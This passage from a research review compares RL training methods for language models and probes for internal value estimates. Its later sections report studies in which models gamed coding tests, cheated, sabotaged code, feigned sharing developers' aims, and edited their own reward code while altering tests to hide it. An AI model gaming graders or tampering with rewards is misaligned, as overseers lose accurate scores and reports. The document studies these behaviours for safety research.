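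They also tried a reward-conditioned method. They labelled each step of a solution good if at least half of the continuations from it reached the right answer, and bad otherwise. They then trained a model on the labelled steps and prompted it to produce good ones. It scored 45% and 51%, below expert iteration and about level with PPO. When the model generated its own labels, it often wrote "bad" and then produced valid steps and a correct final answer, so training on explicit labels for the chance of success had not taught it to predict success reliably.

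In these PPO runs, the critic shared layers with the policy. Havrilla and colleagues blocked the critic's gradients from reaching the shared layers because those gradients interfered with the policy's updates and made training unstable. The critic's reward predictions could still affect the policy through the advantages, but training the critic to make those predictions could not change the policy's layers.

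They attribute the similar results to the fact that all the methods explored little beyond what the pretrained models could already produce. They also note that earlier work found PPO better than filtering at satisfying human preferences. They suggest that PPO's limits on how far the policy can move keep it from exploiting an unreliable reward model, which is rarely a danger when a program checks a numerical answer.

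### The reverse result in small models

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models so that they knew what was in the pretraining data. The data included up to three collections of solved math problems in recognizable formats, such as TinyGSM, whose solutions are short Python functions. They then trained the models on GSM8K questions. A 150-million-parameter model whose pretraining included eight passes over TinyGSM reached 60% test accuracy with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration. Expert iteration also consistently trailed PPO in their other comparisons.

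Under PPO, the models quickly settled on a single format, while expert iteration shifted the mix only slightly. That format was usually the most accurate one, with one exception. One model began with 28% of its answers in TinyGSM format and 62% in a competing code format, and PPO moved it to TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the competing format's share of the pretraining text, the model started with a similar mix, but PPO moved it to the competing format, even though TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start. Final accuracy was lower than in the first run. This result is hard to reconcile with a policy that chooses a format by accurately estimating which will succeed. A simpler possibility is that the competing format improved faster with practice, as the more common skill can in the toy model of reward-seeking.

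Zhao and colleagues suspect that expert iteration did badly because they restarted from the original pretrained model in every round. But Havrilla and colleagues also restarted, and found it crucial for the best performance. In theory, restarting makes no difference if the model fits the filtered data perfectly, because it reaches the same policy from any starting point. But Zhao and colleagues made only two passes over the data in each round, which may have left the fit incomplete, whereas PPO's small changes accumulate.

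The studies also differ in how long they ran expert iteration. Havrilla and colleagues repeated it until it stopped helping, while Zhao and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds. Havrilla and colleagues' PPO runs collapsed without a KL penalty of 0.05, while Zhao and colleagues used 0.001, which allows the policy to move further from its starting point. TinyGSM derives from GSM8K's training questions, so the small models had already learned unusually relevant behaviors for PPO to amplify. A shortage of samples is a less likely cause, since Zhao and colleagues' methods trained on roughly comparable numbers of them. Neither team varied all these factors one at a time, so the conflicting results remain partly unexplained.

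### When filtering nearly catches up

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested a filtering method without restarts. In each iteration, the method sampled four attempts at each of 1,024 math problems from the current model and fine-tuned that model on the correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3%, compared with 52.5% for PPO and 56.3% for GRPO. Adding importance weights and clipping to the method raised its accuracy to 56.1%. On Llama 3.2 3B, the modified method reached 27.6%, between PPO's 26.9% and GRPO's 28.4%.

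Correcting for stale samples closed most of the gap between simple filtering and GRPO. The corrected filter learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. Then its entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, settled at a low level, and progress slowed. When a model keeps writing nearly the same solution, it has few new examples to learn from. On the Llama model, raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% kept entropy higher and improved the later results.

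Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO beat plain REINFORCE, which scored 53.9% on the Qwen model and 24.2% on the Llama model. With rewards of 1 and −1, plain REINFORCE lowers the probability of all four attempts at a problem the model never solves. Dropping those problems brought the largest improvement. Dropping the problems it always solved did little by itself, and so did dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO's main advantage in these tests therefore came from skipping the problems the model never solved, which is done by the training code and not by the network.

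### Training on failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*) trained some models only on negative samples to find out what those samples contribute. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B make eight attempts at each of 7,500 competition problems, and either reinforced only the right answers or penalized only the wrong ones. They measured pass@k, the percentage of test problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

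| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| Both, right answers at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 |

The model's accuracy on single attempts (pass@1) rose by 12.5 points, although no update reinforced a right answer. Reinforcing only right answers also raised pass@1, but it narrowed the range of problems the model could solve in many tries. Qwen3-4B can reason at length before answering but did not do so in this experiment. Reinforcing right answers did not improve it, while penalizing wrong ones raised its pass@1 to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with long reasoning switched on.

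Training only on successes (rewards of 1 and 0) and training only on failures (rewards of 0 and −1) give the same expected policy gradient on fresh samples, because the two sets of rewards differ only by a constant. The measured differences must come from the ways real training departs from this ideal, including small samples, several updates on each batch and a loss averaged over tokens.

An example with three possible words shows the effect of small samples. Suppose the model begins its next step with "multiply" half the time, "add" 30% of the time and "count" 20% of the time, and only "add" and "count" lead to the right answer. After a failed attempt that began with "multiply", REINFORCE changes the three logits in the proportions −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, so the alternatives gain in proportion to their existing probabilities. After a successful attempt that began with "add", the changes are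 −0.5 for "multiply", +0.7 for "add" and −0.2 for "count", even though "count" also leads to the right answer.

Both methods change the logits by −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10 on average over all possible samples. But a small batch may include "add" and miss "count". Copying successes then makes "count" less likely to appear in the next batch, and after many rounds it can vanish. Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation of why training on right answers reduces diversity. This explanation requires only that the starting model give good alternatives some probability, not that the network represent the reward.

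With stale samples, the two methods differ even on average, so the balance between successes and failures matters more. Le Roux and colleagues varied this balance with the baseline. If rewards are 1 and −1, subtracting a baseline c gives right answers a weight of 1 − c and wrong ones 1 + c. When a share p of the dataset is right, the effective share of right answers becomes

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)].

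When half the answers in a dataset are right, a baseline of 0.8 makes the effective share 10%. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B did best with an effective share of 10% to 20%, whether 10% or 50% of the answers in the dataset were right. In another experiment with repeated rounds, the team kept only the first right answer to each problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. Accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for random samples.

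These results favor training on failures, while Xiong and colleagues found that training on some failures does harm. The starting model may explain the difference. Xiong and colleagues tested which samples to drop using the Llama model, which averaged 13% before training and so probably failed many problems on all four attempts. Penalizing a wrong answer shifts probability to the model's other possible answers, which helps little if nearly all of those are wrong too. Zhu and colleagues recommend their method for models with strong prior knowledge.

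### A controlled comparison from 2026

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a larger gap and tried to identify its causes. The task was to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers and report one number, such as a sum. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 problems of mixed difficulty. Filtering used 192 attempts per problem, all drawn from the base model at the start, while GRPO drew the same total of 19,200 attempts over 300 updates. To give filtering a fair chance, Chaudhry tried 27 configurations of it across three sets of problems but ran GRPO with a single borrowed recipe.

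The base model solved 67.3% of the test problems, the filtered model 69.6% and the GRPO model 78.8%. Across the three problem sets, GRPO led the filtered model by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points. Answers that hit the length limit scored zero, and GRPO's hit it more often, so the limit did not create its lead. The experiment covers one synthetic task and one base model, with three runs per condition.

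One proposed explanation for GRPO's advantage is that it concentrates on problems the model sometimes solves. Chaudhry predicted that restricting filtering to the 73 problems with mixed results in eight trial attempts would recover most of that advantage. Accuracy was instead 2.7 points lower than with all 100 problems, a difference small enough to be noise, so choosing the same problems as GRPO was not enough to match the prediction.

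Drawing fresh samples from the latest model helped more. Chaudhry did this for three rounds of filtering on those 73 problems and recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The experiment does not separate the several possible causes of the remaining 7.7 points. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, drew more of them on this set, and learned from failures. It also weighted problems differently. In the mixed set, about a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 successes that filtering copied. GRPO made most of its gains on hard problems, raising accuracy on them from 29% to 58%, while filtering did not improve it.

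Xiong and colleagues' filter refreshed its samples at every iteration and almost matched GRPO, so frequent refreshing could account for much of the remaining difference. Filtering with 300 refreshes on Chaudhry's task would test this. The gain was in reliability, since with 64 attempts per problem the base model solved 98% of a subset of 100 test problems and the GRPO models solved about 96%. Chaudhry also found that rewarding answers for having the right form, whether or not they were correct, left accuracy at 63.7%. The gain therefore depended on the reward tracking correctness, and such a reward can produce it simply by determining which attempts the updates strengthen.

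### Generalizing and forgetting

Accuracy on familiar tasks might miss what RL adds. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then tested the models with changed rules or visuals. The RL models generalized to the changed tasks, while the SFT models appeared to have memorized the training rules. The RL runs still needed some SFT first to stabilize the format of the model's answers.

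If RL teaches a model to pursue reward, one would expect it to adapt better than an SFT model when the rules change. But RL differs from SFT on supplied answers in several ways: the model trains on its own attempts, those attempts change as it improves, and it learns from failures. Comparing the two can't show which of these differences matters.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated two of them while studying how much models forget. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO preserved old abilities much better than SFT. On the chemistry questions, they then compared four methods:

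| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current model | Filtering, refreshed constantly | GRPO |
| Fixed samples from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO, which contrasts right and wrong answers |

Filtering with constantly refreshed samples behaved like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. GRPO's advantage over SFT therefore came from fresh samples rather than negative weights. This contradicts a concurrent study in which Lai and colleagues credited the negative examples.

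Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, this explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the amount of change in the network's activations explained only about half. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. In the small experiment, they could also calculate which fully correct set of labels was closest to the original network's outputs, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. A model can thus gain RL's advantage by imitating suitable examples.

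They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training finds the fully successful policy closest to the starting one. But they model training as alternating between filtering the policy's outputs and refitting the policy to those that remain, so the proof describes expert iteration more directly than policy gradients. The closest successful policy would preserve the ratio between equally rewarded motives, but an exact policy gradient does not always preserve it.

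Other researchers have tried to give SFT some of RL's advantages by changing its training data or the weight of each example. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to close the generalization gap in models that process images and text. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) kept a teacher model's solutions and changed only their weights. Before each update, the model being trained attempted the problem twice, and the teacher's solution got a weight of 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, so problems the model could already solve counted for little.

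The benefit of the new weights depended on the model's size. On a benchmark of 500 competition problems, Qwen3 1.7B scored 52.2% after ordinary SFT, 57.4% after SFT with the new weights and 59.4% after GRPO. The weights closed most of the gap between ordinary SFT and GRPO for that model, but none of it for the 0.6B model. There, both forms of SFT, which train on someone else's solutions, reached 24.2%, while GRPO, which trains on the model's own, reached 36.2%.

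### What accuracy cannot reveal

Fresh samples, negative weights and the choice of problems could in principle explain these gaps without assuming that the models represent reward, though Chaudhry's remaining 7.7 points still have no tested explanation. This does not show that the trained models lack a desire for reward.

In most of these experiments, a program compares the final answer with a known correct one, so a model whose goal is to solve the problem would get the same score as one whose goal is to satisfy the checker. The filtering in expert iteration can also strengthen reward-seeking, so when expert iteration matches GRPO, either both methods or neither may have produced it.

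Penalties for wrong answers are similarly ambiguous, because either of two effects would raise pass@1. The penalties might only suppress particular mistakes, or they might strengthen an internal check that estimates whether a solution is going wrong, which would be a form of success prediction.

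## What a model learns from rewarded samples besides the reward

A reward multiplies the update for a whole rollout, so training can also strengthen things in the rollout that the grader never checked. Researchers can test how much this matters by keeping the rollouts but making the reward meaningless.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Suppose the grader ignores the model's answer and tosses a coin. Because the reward is independent of the answer, its average contribution to the policy gradient is zero, as with a constant reward. Filtering also gives the model nothing to learn, because a random half of its fresh rollouts has, on average, the same mix of behaviors as the full set.

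Random rewards can still change the model in a single batch. If four attempts get rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, GRPO gives them advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1 and reinforces the first and third, however bad they are. The opposite rewards are equally likely and would reverse every advantage. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) proves that the update therefore averages zero but has nonzero variance. The variance depends on the model and the prompt, which determine what responses the model samples and which parameters those responses affect.

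Random selection can make a model's more common habits replace the others, even when the reward doesn't favor them. Suppose a model uses one approach to a problem 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. A developer draws sixteen rollouts, keeps or discards each by coin toss, refits the model to the ones kept, and repeats. The first approach may rise to 80% in one round and fall to 60% in the next. Eventually one approach disappears, and in 70% of runs the first one remains. But average accuracy across many runs stays where it began, so chance alone can't explain a consistent rise in accuracy.

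### A habit of writing Python

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Changing the probability of a reward from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 affected the speed of the improvement more than its final size. With a probability of zero, every advantage was zero and nothing changed.

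Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a habit from pretraining. Before RL, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than answers in prose alone. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%.

Two interventions support this explanation. Making the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded every answer that had something in the box for the final result, even if it was wrong. This raised accuracy by 13.8 points, but the gain vanished when they withheld the reward from answers containing Python. They treat code as one example of a useful habit and mention others, such as avoiding repetition.

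Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models generally had no such habit to strengthen, and they mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. One fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 did write code in 98% of its answers, but those answers were right only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for its answers without code.

### Why coin tosses might favor a habit

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping turns random rewards into a bias toward common behavior. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, while a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. When they removed clipping, code use and accuracy no longer rose reliably. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the effects of random rewards to departures from the true policy gradient. Two algorithms that follow this gradient more closely left accuracy flat under random rewards, while PPO and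 GRPO changed it considerably. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. On a two-armed bandit with equal rewards for both arms, GRPO drifted toward the arm that the starting policy was more likely to choose, and plain REINFORCE did not.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about clipping. When they trained the same Qwen model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also trained a Llama model that had learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the gradients exploded and performance collapsed.

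Chen and colleagues think that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because those rewards harm them less. If n of G attempts are right, correct rewards give the right answers a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues show that the expected loss of advantage under random rewards is also n(G − n)/G, so on average random rewards do not favor right answers. With sixteen attempts, the expected loss falls from 4 when eight are right to 3 when twelve are right. This can help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their accuracy rises.

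Memorization may also explain the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen's training data ends. The review describes the cause as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

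### Identical samples, different students

Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, so the models could not have memorized the answers. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had switched to a data mixture with more curated and task-focused text. They stored rollouts from each checkpoint, assigned them random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same rollouts and rewards. They ran each combination sixteen times.

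| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best run's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

In one run, the later checkpoint reached 80% after training on rollouts from a model that solved only 2.5% of the test problems. The rewards and answers in those rollouts could not have taught the checkpoint much arithmetic, so it must already have had most of the ability. The updates made it use that ability more reliably.

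The prompts mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. Training with random rewards then raised another OLMo 2 checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs.

The effect of random rewards is less dependable than the best runs suggest. The later checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average when it trained on its own fresh rollouts, but this came mainly from four of the eight runs. Across twelve checkpoints from that stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. At the end of pretraining, random rewards added 4.3 points on average, while correct rewards added 79.5. The smaller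 SmolLM2 1.7B gained little from random rewards at any tested checkpoint.

Whatever causes the gains, the models cannot have learned them from the content of the reward. Mao and colleagues prove that replacing the answer checker with any other leaves the distribution of these training runs unchanged, since the coin tosses do not depend on it. A higher score after RL alone is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about what its grader rewards. Random rewards would also be a useful control for the increase in reasoning about graders during o3's training. If that reasoning also became more common under random rewards, its growth would not show that it had helped the model earn reward.

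### Rewarding wrong answers

Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding only wrong answers, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 points. The rewarded answers were the ones the model gave most often, on problems where its most common answer was wrong. If training made the model give its most common answer more consistently, it would earn more reward on those problems and also do better on test problems where its most common answer was right.

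Shao and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was largely sound. The model also had to produce a clear final answer to get any reward. Under all three explanations, the model responded to the reward but did not learn to give wrong answers.

### Honest programs, suspicious reasoning

A model can also learn an unwanted habit from perfectly graded samples, as Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Their coding problems came with test cases, one of which could be incorrect. A model could write a correct program and fail the incorrect test, or game the tests by adding a special case to pass it. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that encouraged gaming and sampled ten attempts at each problem. They then fine-tuned the model on only the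 honest solutions, without the system prompt. This is filtering with correct labels, except that the prompt used for sampling differed from the one used in training.

Although none of the programs it copied gamed the tests, the model gamed tests more often after training, including on new problems of the same kind. Azarbal and colleagues report that it did so nearly as often as a model they had trained only on solutions that gamed the tests. One reader objected that this comparison is unfair because the second model was trained with the prompt that encouraged gaming still in place, and so may have learned to game tests mainly when told to.

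The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as incorrect. Most of the other traces looked unproblematic.

A made-up example shows how honest samples can have this effect. Suppose a model normally considers gaming the tests in 10% of its rollouts and does it in half of those, so it games 5% of the time. With the encouraging prompt, it considers gaming in 80% of rollouts and again does it in half of those. Filtering removes the 40 rollouts in every 100 that game. Of the 60 that remain, 40 consider gaming and decide against it. A model that copied these samples perfectly would consider gaming two thirds of the time and never do it. But suppose brief training teaches the model to consider gaming that often and reduces how often it follows through only from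 50% to 20%. It would then game the tests in about 13% of rollouts, up from 5%.

In the same example, a model that started out gaming 45% of the time would improve if it ended at 13%. Azarbal and colleagues saw a similar split when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Gaming increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. In every case, the rate was higher than after training with the encouraging prompt left in. If this explanation is right, much longer training should reduce gaming in all of them.

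The researchers considered several other explanations. One was that the AI judge screening the programs might have missed some gamed ones. Azarbal checked many of the 146 samples by hand and removed two or three that were gamed. The effect had also appeared in an earlier version that needed no judge because the model chose between two programs. Another possibility was "subliminal" learning, in which a model passes a trait to copies of itself through text that seems unrelated to the trait. The results on other models make this unlikely to explain the whole effect. The experiments did not include training on the programs alone or on rewritten reasoning. If the reasoning is responsible, the increase should mostly disappear in those runs.

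Turner thinks the result supports the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A commenter pointed out that the experiment supports a narrower claim. Training made a kind of written reasoning more likely, but that reasoning was part of the text the model was copying. Gradient descent makes the text more probable through whatever change is easiest, which may not strengthen the computation that originally produced it. To test Turner's broader claim, researchers would need samples with the same text but different internal causes.

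### Changing the prompt around a rewarded answer

Azarbal and colleagues made a model worse by hiding the instruction that had prompted its reasoning. Other researchers change the prompt to limit what a model learns from behavior the grader should not have rewarded.

*Inoculation prompting* means requesting the unwanted behavior in the training prompt, or stating there that it is acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in RL by giving a pretrained model information about ways to cheat and training it on real coding environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging code and pretending to share its developers' aims. When they added one line to the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but other misbehavior fell by 75–90%.

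The grader rewarded the same cheating with and without the added line, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned. One explanation is that without the line, cheating is evidence of bad character or disregard for instructions, and training strengthens those traits along with the cheating. With the line, the model can cheat and still be following instructions. Mallen and Shlegeris described a similar ambiguity, in which the same update can teach a model either a new goal or a new belief about what its developers want.

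The prompt may also reduce how much training has to change the model. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time under a neutral prompt and 80% of the time under a prompt that permits cheating. To reach 99%, training must raise the log-odds of cheating by 6.8 in the first case but only 3.2 in the second. The second case therefore leaves less change to carry over to other prompts.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) describes recontextualization, a method that samples responses using a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains the model as though it had written them in response to a prompt that permits misbehavior. The method stopped models from learning to flatter users, add special cases for incorrect tests, overwrite evaluation functions, or satisfy the grader's criteria at the expense of good answers.

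| Method | Prompt during sampling | Prompt during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azarbal and colleagues' experiment | Encourages gaming | Neutral | More gaming, despite honest samples |
| Inoculation prompting in RL | Permits gaming | Permits gaming | Gaming continues, other misbehavior falls |
| Recontextualization | Discourages gaming | Permits gaming | Less gaming |

Recontextualization trains a model on samples under a different prompt from the one that produced them. The samples are therefore off-policy, and the exact link between imitation and the policy gradient no longer holds. Recontextualization can also slow learning. In a GRPO experiment that already had a strong monitor for misbehavior, it produced lower scores than standard training, both from the grader and on the real task.

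None of these experiments tests whether the models wanted reward, since a model that cheats under a permissive prompt may only be following the prompt.

### From flattery to editing the reward

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), an earlier Anthropic study, tested whether rewarding mild gaming leads to worse gaming. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from agreeing with users' political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, which they had never trained it to edit. They used both expert iteration and PPO, so the study was not limited to policy gradients.

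The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also altered tests that could have revealed the change. Turner gives a lower figure of 8 in 33,000. Both rates are far below 1%, even after training that pushed the model toward tampering, and Turner takes this as evidence that RL does not readily produce reward optimizers.

A comparison with a model that had not been through the training series supports the opposite reading. That model never tampered in 100,000 trials, while the trained model was counted as tampering in 45 of 32,768. Even if the true count were only 8, the odds of all eight falling in the trained model's trials would be about 1 in 70,000 if both models tampered at the same rate. So the training very probably did cause the tampering. Starting from a rate of 45 in 32,768, ten rounds of perfect reweighting would make tampering more common than other behavior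 if it earned twice the reward.

Both readings fit the data, because Turner's concerns what the model usually prefers and the other concerns what further training might strengthen. But even the 45 cases don't show that the model preferred reward to completing its task. Training had already rewarded it for altering a checklist, and editing a score may extend that habit. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks reduced tampering but did not eliminate it.

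*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) found tampering without such a series. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gamed tasks after repeatedly reflecting on their attempts and feedback within one context, with no change to their weights. Training GPT-4o-mini on successful outputs from this process by expert iteration, which uses filtering and imitation but no policy gradient, was enough for it to edit its own reward function in very rare cases.

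*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, from 2026, describes training models directly in flawed environments. One of its four tasks had a score field that the model could change, and models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so it did not reliably reveal the exploits. The exploits carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent. This is evidence that RL can teach tampering when tampering increases reward, but not that it produces a general preference for reward.

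In several cases, exploits learned through RL persisted longer than the same exploits learned by imitation. This might be because RL instilled a stronger motive, or because it gave the model more practice on its own samples. Student models also picked up exploits from fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs, without receiving any reward. Reasoning about scores can spread in the same way, because weighted training copies it along with the answer. When a model trains on its own fresh rollouts, such reasoning becomes more common on average only if it tends to accompany reward. Samples from another model or another prompt can introduce much more of it, even if the grader rewards only honest work.

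## Probes for expected success inside language models

When a model drops an approach halfway through a math problem, it may be acting on an internal estimate of its chances of success, or it may have learned only that certain mistakes tend to come before the word "wait". Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using benchmark scores, so they look for the estimate in the model's activations. They have found evidence that several language models predict success, but much of this ability seems to predate RL.

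### Value and temporal-difference error

The value of a situation is the reward that a policy can expect from that point on:

V(s) = E[r | s].

Here s is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the average is over all the ways this model might continue. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the value is the probability of a pass. Researchers can estimate it by having the model finish the same partial program many times and calculating the fraction that pass.

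The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how much one step changes the value:

δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_(t−1)),

where the discount γ is close to 1 in the experiments below. At the end of the rollout, the actual reward replaces the first term. A made-up coding rollout shows how this works with γ = 1:

| Event | Value afterwards | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the task | 0.4 | |
| It picks a suitable algorithm | 0.7 | +0.3 |
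| It introduces a bug | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| It finds and fixes the bug | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| The tests pass | 1 (the reward) | +0.1 |

The errors add up to 0.6, which is the final reward minus the value at the start. A positive error means things are going better than expected. In animals, dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that resembles this error.

Value depends on the policy, since a half-written program has a higher value for a model that can finish it. It also depends on the grader. If the tests accept hardcoded answers, a hardcoded program has a value of 1 even though it is useless. In most of the experiments below, a program checks answers to math problems, so an answer is rewarded exactly when it is correct. A probe that predicts success in this setting could be detecting the model's estimate of correctness or its estimate of reward.

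### Training a probe and pruning it

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value in the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They call each number a neuron, but "coordinate" is more accurate. Their probe is a small network with one intermediate layer and a single output. The language model writes solutions with its weights fixed, and the probe learns to predict value from the hidden state at each token. Training minimizes the squared TD error, which moves each prediction toward the next one and the last prediction toward the actual reward.

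Xu and colleagues test the probe after the model has read a problem but before it writes anything. They report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

They then prune the probe by removing the coordinates with the smallest weights. On two sets of math problems, the AUROC of probes on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model hardly fell even when fewer than 1% of the coordinates remained. The pattern also appeared on coding and instruction-following tasks and in models from other families. They call the surviving coordinates value neurons.

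In principle, a few coordinates can be enough, because the best prediction of a pass or failure is a single number. But pruning changes only the probe, so it shows which coordinates a probe can get the information from, not whether the model also uses them.

### Zeroing the coordinates

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these coordinates by ablating them, which means setting them to zero while the model ran. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that normally solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems, and zeroed 1% of the coordinates in one layer at a time. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of coordinates chosen at random, by a probe for the next token, or by Wanda, a standard method for finding the important parts of a network.

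| Layer | Value coordinates | Random coordinates | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Zeroing the value coordinates in layer 2 also cut accuracy on grade-school math from 93.0% to 52.8% and on a science reasoning test from 82.2% to 66.2%. Factual recall changed little, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one benchmark and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

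Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different rollouts might select different coordinates. The selected coordinates might also overlap with the few that have unusually large activations, and zeroing those could damage the model regardless of what they represent. Zeroing influential layer 2 components chosen in four other ways lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value coordinates. This makes the second confound less likely, but Xu and colleagues still list it as unresolved.

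Another possible explanation for the contrast with factual recall is that solutions to math problems are long and factual answers are short. Suppose the ablation gives the model a 0.25% chance at each token of making an error that ruins the answer. A 300-token solution would then avoid such an error 47% of the time, and a five-token name 99% of the time. Accuracy on MATH500 would fall to about 35% while factual recall stayed almost the same, even if the coordinates had nothing to do with reward.

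The label also does not easily explain such a large drop in accuracy. A student who lost all sense of how an exam was going might stop too early or persist too long with a bad method, but could still do arithmetic. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the coordinates in layer 5 carry something more basic, perhaps alongside an estimate of success.

### Coordinates that follow surprises

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict TD errors. They split each solution into paragraphs, estimated the value at every boundary by having the model finish the solution several times, and took the differences between successive estimates. They kept only paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, for both training and testing. A small share of the coordinates was again enough, and they call these coordinates dopamine neurons.

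In the examples shown, coordinate 1517 in layer 5 of the 14-billion-parameter model peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. Zeroing the top 20% of value coordinates in earlier layers shifted these peaks and dips, while zeroing a random 20% had little effect.

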